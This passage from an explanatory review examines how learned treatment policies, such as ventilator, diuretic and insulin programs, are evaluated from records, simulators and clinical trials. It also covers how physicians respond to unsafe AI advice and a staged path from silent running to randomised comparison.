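Researchers usually count ventilator-free days over 28 days and give a patient who dies a score of zero, so the measure is very sensitive to who was likely to die anyway. Suppose every survivor has 20 ventilator-free days. If 15% of the patients whose care closely matched the policy die and 40% of the others do, the averages are 17 and 12 days. Before adjustment, severity of illness alone could produce that 5-day difference. Weighting removes the difference due to severity to the extent that the records show how ill the patients were, but a physician may have changed a setting because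 of something the records captured poorly.

The Mayo Clinic result makes it less likely that the association is due to chance or to a peculiarity of the Seoul records. It is much weaker evidence against hidden severity as the explanation, because patients who are hard to ventilate probably do worse, and receive more unusual settings, in both places. The researchers also ran fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured VentPilot over the clinicians on the study's reward, not in days. This result also depends on recorded care, so the same hidden differences could bias it in the same direction.

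VentPilot's recommendations therefore resemble the care given to patients who did well at two hospitals. This is a good reason to study the system further, as its developers recommend, but it does not show that following the recommendations would get any patient off a ventilator sooner.

Agreement with clinicians cannot replace that evidence, even when researchers measure it on current patients. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a prospective study of another ventilator program. The study's main endpoint is the share of time in which clinicians' settings match the program's. A high share would show that the program is close to current practice, but not that using it improves care.

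### A diuretic policy that mostly defers

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, chose a question that old records are better able to answer. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid through the kidneys, and doctors often disagree about when to start or stop them. The policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day for at most eight days, whereas the AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations every four hours. The data covered 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who needed extra oxygen. The procedure had five steps:

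1. Set aside all 6,805 stays from 2019 for the final test, and split the 29,765 earlier stays into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Group similar patient-days into states, and check that patients move between states and that no few states dominate.
3. Estimate how often clinicians give the drug in each state. Applied to the 2019 stays, this estimate of their policy gave a mortality of 6.2%, the same as the actual rate.
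4. Train policies that avoid rare actions and uncertain states, and choose the settings that do well across the ten splits. Where neither choice makes much difference to the outcome, leave the decision to the clinician.
5. Evaluate the final policy on the 2019 stays with weighted importance sampling, and compare the result with three other estimators.

The final policy deferred to clinicians in 36 of its 60 states, recommended their most common choice in 22, and recommended the opposite in 2. Deferring also helps the evaluation because the policy's probabilities are then the clinicians' own, which makes the ratio for that day 1 and leaves the patient's weight unchanged.

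For stays that included one of the two states where the policy disagreed with most clinicians, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2% (95% interval for the reduction: 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points). If these states are of average size, at most about 1,800 stays in 2019 included one, and the policy would have prevented at most 29 of that year's 423 deaths. The claim is modest and concerns two identifiable groups of patients, so cardiologists or lung specialists can examine it directly.

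The procedure does not remove hidden confounding. Doctors may have withheld the drug from some patients for reasons that the 243 recorded features do not capture, and the confidence interval accounts only for random variation. All the patients came from one hospital.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who receives an estimate of this kind can ask the developer for several checks:

- Report the effective sample size, and compare the weighted patients with the whole cohort on age, diagnosis and severity at admission. A large difference means that the estimate is for a different group of patients.
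- Apply the estimator to the clinicians' own policy on records that played no part in training. It should reproduce the recorded death rate. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since the clinicians' policy is the easiest one to evaluate.
- Use at least two estimators that fail in different ways, such as weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. If they disagree, one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may still share a hidden confounder.
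- State how many policies the developer tried. If 500 policies are all exactly as good as the clinicians, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, the best of them will appear about 3 points better. The final test should use a later year or another hospital, and the developer should run it only once.
- Evaluate a policy that gives no treatment and one that chooses at random. If either appears to beat the clinicians, the reviewer should distrust the other estimates too.
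- Evaluate a plain clone in the same way, both when it samples its treatments as clinicians do and when it always takes their most common choice. In the dosing example these two versions save 83.6% and 85.0% of patients. If a learned policy scored 85.3%, a clone that never saw an outcome would account for 1.4 of its 1.7 points of improvement.
- Repeat any comparison of matching and non-matching patients with the clone's recommendations. If patients who match the clone also have the lowest mortality, the pattern probably reflects which patients are easy to treat.

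## Experimenting safely: simulators and clinical trials

Nobody has given the very high dose, so neither old records nor clinicians can show whether it works. Finding out takes experiments, either on simulated patients or on real ones under rules that limit the harm a wrong guess can do.

### What a patient simulator can reveal

A program tested in a simulator can make fatal mistakes without harming anyone. The UVA/Padova simulator, which Frost and colleagues used for their virtual trial, calculates how blood glucose responds to insulin and food in 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes. These virtual people differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how quickly their stomachs empty. Because its equations describe how insulin works, the simulator can estimate the effect of a dose that no clinician has tried. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal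 studies, but not for human trials.

The version that Frost and colleagues used shows a program only the glucose level, the infusion rate, the time of day and any recent carbohydrates. A real patient may also have an infection or failing kidneys, or a nurse may forget to record a meal. If the equations leave something out, a program that looks safe in simulation can be dangerous on a ward.

Other simulators are learned from patient records instead of built from physiology. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a model of the patient as part of a study covering 119,941 treatment days from 12,981 people in hospital. Its glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in one test set and 2.3 in another. With an error of that size, a patient's real glucose could be 3.4, which is too low, when the model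 predicts a healthy 5.5. Such a simulator also inherits any hidden confounding in the records, and its estimate for a dose that nobody received is a guess.

A bad result in a good simulator is therefore a strong reason to stop, while a good result is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

### ResidencyRL: practising consultations

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) uses simulation to teach a language model to conduct a consultation. The model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, plays the doctor and exchanges text messages with a second copy that plays the patient. One simulated patient, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips, mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the doctor asks. The pill is lisinopril, which is causing the swelling, so a doctor who does not ask will probably miss the diagnosis.

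Training works like this:

1. Draw a case from about 57,000 generated ones. About 83% of the training mix is routine consultations, 15% involves a hidden fact like the name of the pill, and 2% involves patients who mislead the doctor or play down an emergency.
2. Let the model conduct the same consultation several times, with up to 60 patient turns each, and submit a diagnosis, an urgency level and a management plan.
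3. Have another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each attempt against the correct answer.
4. Make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely.

The grade is

$$R=3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}d+\tfrac{3}{9}m+\tfrac{1}{9}(c+n+h+y)\right)-P$$

where $d$ is the score for diagnosis, $m$ for management, $c$ for communication, $n$ for documentation, $h$ for history-taking and $y$ for style, each between 0 and 1. $P$ is a penalty of up to 3 points. In the misleading cases, missing a warning sign costs 3 points, which cancels a perfect score.

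The table compares the model before and after training on 200 new misleading cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended something contraindicated | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The reduction in contraindicated actions could be due to chance, and the trained model still missed warning signs in almost a third of these cases. Misleading patients made up only 2% of its training, so an obvious next step would be to show it more of them, much as Boecking and Philipp showed their clone more dangerous states.

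These scores come from the same kind of automatic grader that supplied the reward, and Liévin and colleagues report that their automatic graders favour the trained model. The better evidence comes from physicians who compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of pairs and the original in 10.3%. In more than half of the pairs, they saw no difference in the safety of the management plan. On cases derived from real hospital records, diagnostic accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

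All these tests compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with a physician. No real patients took part, and the simulated ones do not respond to treatment. The consultation ends once the model prescribes, and the grader judges the prescription against existing medical knowledge. ResidencyRL can therefore teach a model to ask about the blood pressure pill, but it cannot show that an untried dose saves lives.

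### Letting chance choose between accepted treatments

A hospital can learn a good deal without trying new treatments. In the dosing example, clinicians already give both the low and the medium dose to patients in the same state. If they are unsure which is better, they can choose between the two doses at random. Exploration then stays within the demonstrated range, because every patient gets a dose that clinicians already use.

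Random choice also removes confounding that no reanalysis of the records could. In the version with unrecorded frailty, a randomised trial would make frail patients equally common on both doses, and the low dose would correctly show higher survival, at about 85.7% against 82.1%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,650 patients per dose. During the trial, 83.9% of patients would survive on average, slightly more than the 83.5% under the clinicians' own choices.

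Randomising would be harmful if clinicians could tell which drug each patient needed. Trials therefore let a clinician exclude a patient from a comparison when one of the options would be wrong for that patient.

The very high dose needs another kind of trial, because no clinician accepts it yet. Researchers usually approach such a dose in small steps. Under one common rule, they give three patients the next higher dose. If none has a serious side effect, they raise the dose again. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and raise it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. If two or more patients do, they stop. A dose that seriously harms 40% of patients still has a 31% chance of passing this test, so passing it only justifies a larger trial.

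### Trials of treatment sequences

A *sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, can randomise the same patient more than once. Suppose 800 patients are randomly assigned to treatment A or B. Those who improve stay on their treatment. The others are randomised again, either to a higher dose of the same drug or to the other drug.

| First treatment | Early result | Next step | Survived |
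|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 improved | Continue | 216 (90%) |
| A | 160 did not | Higher dose for 80 | 56 (70%) |
| A | | Switch for 80 | 64 (80%) |
| B | 280 improved | Continue | 238 (85%) |
| B | 120 did not | Higher dose for 60 | 39 (65%) |
| B | | Switch for 60 | 45 (75%) |

B looks better at first because 70% of its patients improve early, compared with 60% on A. But starting with A and switching if it fails saves 86% of patients (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80%), while starting with B and switching if it fails saves 82%. Stopping the trial at the early result would have led to the wrong choice of first drug.

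The calculation is the importance weighting used in off-policy evaluation, except that the researchers set the treatment probabilities themselves, so they do not need a clone to estimate them, and no hidden confounder can have influenced the choice of treatment. A patient who improves on A had a 1 in 2 chance of that treatment and gets a weight of 2. A patient who does not improve on A and then switches had a 1 in 4 chance and gets a weight of 4. This gives (2 × 216 + 4 × 64) / 800, which is again 86%.

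In this trial, 320 of the 800 patients followed the policy that starts with A and switches. If researchers randomised between two options at each of 18 decisions, only one patient in 262,144 would follow any given sequence. Researchers can therefore use a SMART to settle a few important decisions, but to test a policy that adjusts treatment every few hours, they have to compare the whole policy with usual care.

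### Shifting patients towards the better treatment

In a trial with fixed groups, half of the patients still receive the worse treatment even after results begin to favour the other. A *response-adaptive* trial changes the proportion of patients assigned to each treatment as results arrive. Suppose a hospital compares the medium dose with the high dose, whose true survival rates are 85% and 70%. After every 100 patients, statisticians calculate the probability that each dose is the better one, and assign the next 100 patients in proportion to the square roots of those probabilities. The square roots make the split less extreme, so an early lucky streak doesn't move nearly everyone to one dose at once.

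| Patients so far | Survived on medium dose | Survived on high dose | Probability that medium is better | Next 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 89% | 74 medium, 26 high |
| 200 | 106 of 124 | 56 of 76 | 98% | 87 medium, 13 high |
| 300 | 180 of 211 | 65 of 89 | over 99% | Trial stops |

Compared with an equal split, 61 fewer patients get the high dose, which avoids about nine deaths. The 20 old records had suggested giving that dose to everyone.

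The method needs outcomes that arrive quickly, and it can mislead if the mix of patients changes during the trial. If later patients are less ill, the favoured dose looks better simply because more of them received it, so statisticians have to compare patients from the same period. Checking the data repeatedly also makes a chance result more likely, so the threshold for stopping must be strict.

REMAP-CAP, an international trial for patients with severe pneumonia, uses this approach on a platform that stays open as treatments are added and removed. It can randomise one patient in several *domains* at once, such as antibiotics and steroids, and clinicians can leave a patient out of any domain that would be unsuitable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a treatment counted as effective once its probability of benefit passed 99%. Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, reached that threshold in late 2020.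 In the published results, 28% of the critically ill patients who received it died in hospital, compared with 36% of those who did not.

### Learned policies tested on patients

Three of the systems in Frost and colleagues' review reached human trials.

The best documented example is the insulin program from Wang and colleagues. Its training combined reinforcement learning with cloning by rewarding good glucose levels, both in the records and in the simulated patient, and penalising doses that differed from the clinicians'. In 2022 it was used to recommend insulin doses for 16 people with type 2 diabetes for up to five days each. The physician in charge confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

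Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range stayed at just over 1%, and nobody had severe low blood sugar.

The trial had no control group, and glucose usually falls when a hospital provides regular meals and adjusts insulin daily, whoever chooses the dose. In planning the trial, Wang and colleagues expected adjustment by clinicians to lower glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L, the same amount it fell with the program. This is consistent with the program working as well as clinicians, but it is not evidence that the program works better. The trial also had too few patients to show that severe episodes are rare. Even if 17% of such patients would have one, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none among 16. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 patients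 without an episode, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested an app for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. It adjusts their pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedule within preset safe limits, and sends uncertain recommendations to a clinician for review. Sixteen men used it for three months, and the median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day. Again there was no control group, and this kind of incontinence often improves by itself within a year. The paper is also inconsistent about exploration, because it rules out real-time exploration in patients but then describes a rule that occasionally tries an alternative to the action that looks best. This matters little when the action is a few extra minutes of exercise,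 but it would have to be settled before a trial that adjusted drug doses.

The remaining trial compared a learned controller with continuous stimulation. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) used past clinical data to train a controller that varies the strength of electrical pulses to the brain. In patients, it controlled symptoms as well as continuous stimulation did and used significantly less energy. They also estimated how well each controller would work before using it on patients, and those estimates ranked the controllers well. This is encouraging for off-policy evaluation in a task with frequent feedback, but it is little evidence that such estimates would be reliable for a sepsis policy, where the main outcome is whether the patient survives, observed once, weeks later.

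Learning during use is easiest to justify when every available action is harmless. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports the REINFORCE trial, in which a program personalised text messages that encouraged patients to take their medicine. Both groups had electronic pill bottles, so any difference between the groups could not be due to the bottles. The researchers still recommend testing how much personalised messages add to ordinary ones. Programs that advise physicians on treatment need the same kind of test, since any second opinion may make a physician more careful.

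### Can the clinician catch a bad recommendation?

In the insulin trial, patients' safety depended on physicians rejecting bad doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined that safeguard with 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite. Each physician assessed a mannequin with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. The physician then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could change the doses.

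Physicians' eyes settled on the advice screen more often in unsafe scenarios (962 times on average) than in safe ones (704 times). Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation rather than the explanations, although the study was too small to rule out a modest increase for the explanations too. Physicians rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings did not match how much they looked at the explanations.

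Final vasopressor doses were 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the safe advice and 0.30 away from the unsafe advice, so physicians did not simply accept the unsafe doses. For fluid, the distances were 171 and 155 ml per hour. These distances do not show how far the advice moved anyone, because they also depend on how extreme it was. A better measure is

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

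A physician who plans a dose of 0.10, sees bad advice to give 0.50 and settles on 0.20 has moved only a quarter of the way toward the advice, for an influence score of 0.25, but has still doubled the dose.

Errors are harder to notice when the advice looks plausible. In two experiments with 223 physicians, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, invented a disease, a drug and an AI system that gave patients meaningless labels of high or low sensitivity to the drug. Each physician decided whether to treat each of 60 patients, learning immediately after each decision whether that patient had recovered. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

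| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "poorly sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "poorly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the false labels look accurate. Because they treated 89% of "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of "poorly sensitive" ones, about 19 of every 30 patients in the first group would recover, compared with about 14 of every 30 in the second. The labels would then seem to predict recovery in the records of a hospital that followed such a program. Only comparing treated with untreated patients under each label would reveal the mistake. In the second experiment,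 physicians left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few cases from which to learn that patients recovered just as often without the drug.

The setting was artificial because physicians had only the label and the outcomes to guide them, and nobody told them whether the AI system was experimental. On a ward they would know the disease, and trusting an established classification is often sensible. But treatment programs are supposed to help most where clinicians are uncertain, and those cases most resemble this setting.

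This evidence also makes a high adoption rate hard to interpret. In an earlier stage of the insulin study, endocrinologists adopted more of the program's plans after working with it for at least two weeks. They may have learned that it was reliable, or they may have stopped checking. A hospital can find out by planting wrong recommendations in simulated cases and counting how many physicians catch. If they catch all of 60 planted errors, the true miss rate is probably below 5%. *Do as AI say*, a study of how advice affects physicians' decisions, also suggests a calibration phase in which test cases show users a system's strengths and weaknesses. If physicians enter their own dose before they see the advice, the hospital can also measure how much the advice influences them.

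### From silent running to a randomised trial

Wang and colleagues started with old records, then moved to blinded expert review, review at the bedside, and finally their small trial. A hospital could use a similar order for any learned policy, adding silent running before the bedside review and a randomised comparison at the end. Before each stage begins, it should decide what would be a reason to stop.

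| Stage | Who sees the advice | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running on live data | Nobody treating the patient | Late or missing inputs; doses above the limit; frequent advice in states with few records |
| Bedside review | Clinicians, who judge it but do not follow it | Advice that reviewers consider dangerous; disagreement that nobody can explain |
| Supervised use in a few patients | Clinicians, who confirm or reject each dose | Serious harm that the advice may have caused; planted errors that clinicians miss in simulation |
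| Randomised comparison | Clinicians in the groups that receive advice | More deaths or serious harm than under usual care; little remaining chance of showing a benefit |

Silent running tests whether the program works with the hospital's real data, including readings that arrive late, but not whether its advice helps, because clinicians treat patients as they would have anyway. Bedside review has the same limit. It also tends to favour a policy that resembles current practice, so reviewers should give reasons for each rejection. A reason such as "this patient is in comfort care" indicates that the state is missing information, whereas "we never do that here" may reflect a habit that the program should improve on.

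The developer should keep the policy fixed during supervised use. If the policy changes after every patient, a harmful result is only weak evidence about the version that the next patient gets. A retrained policy should go back to silent running.

The randomised comparison is the first stage that can show a benefit, and it needs the most patients. In the dosing example, perfect adherence to the clone's most common choice raises survival from 83.6% to 85%. Detecting that difference takes about 10,600 patients in each group. A third group could receive advice from a plain clone, which would show whether any benefit comes from the learned improvements or just from more consistent care. Randomising whole wards instead of individual patients keeps clinicians from applying what they learn from the program to patients in the usual-care group, but it requires more patients.
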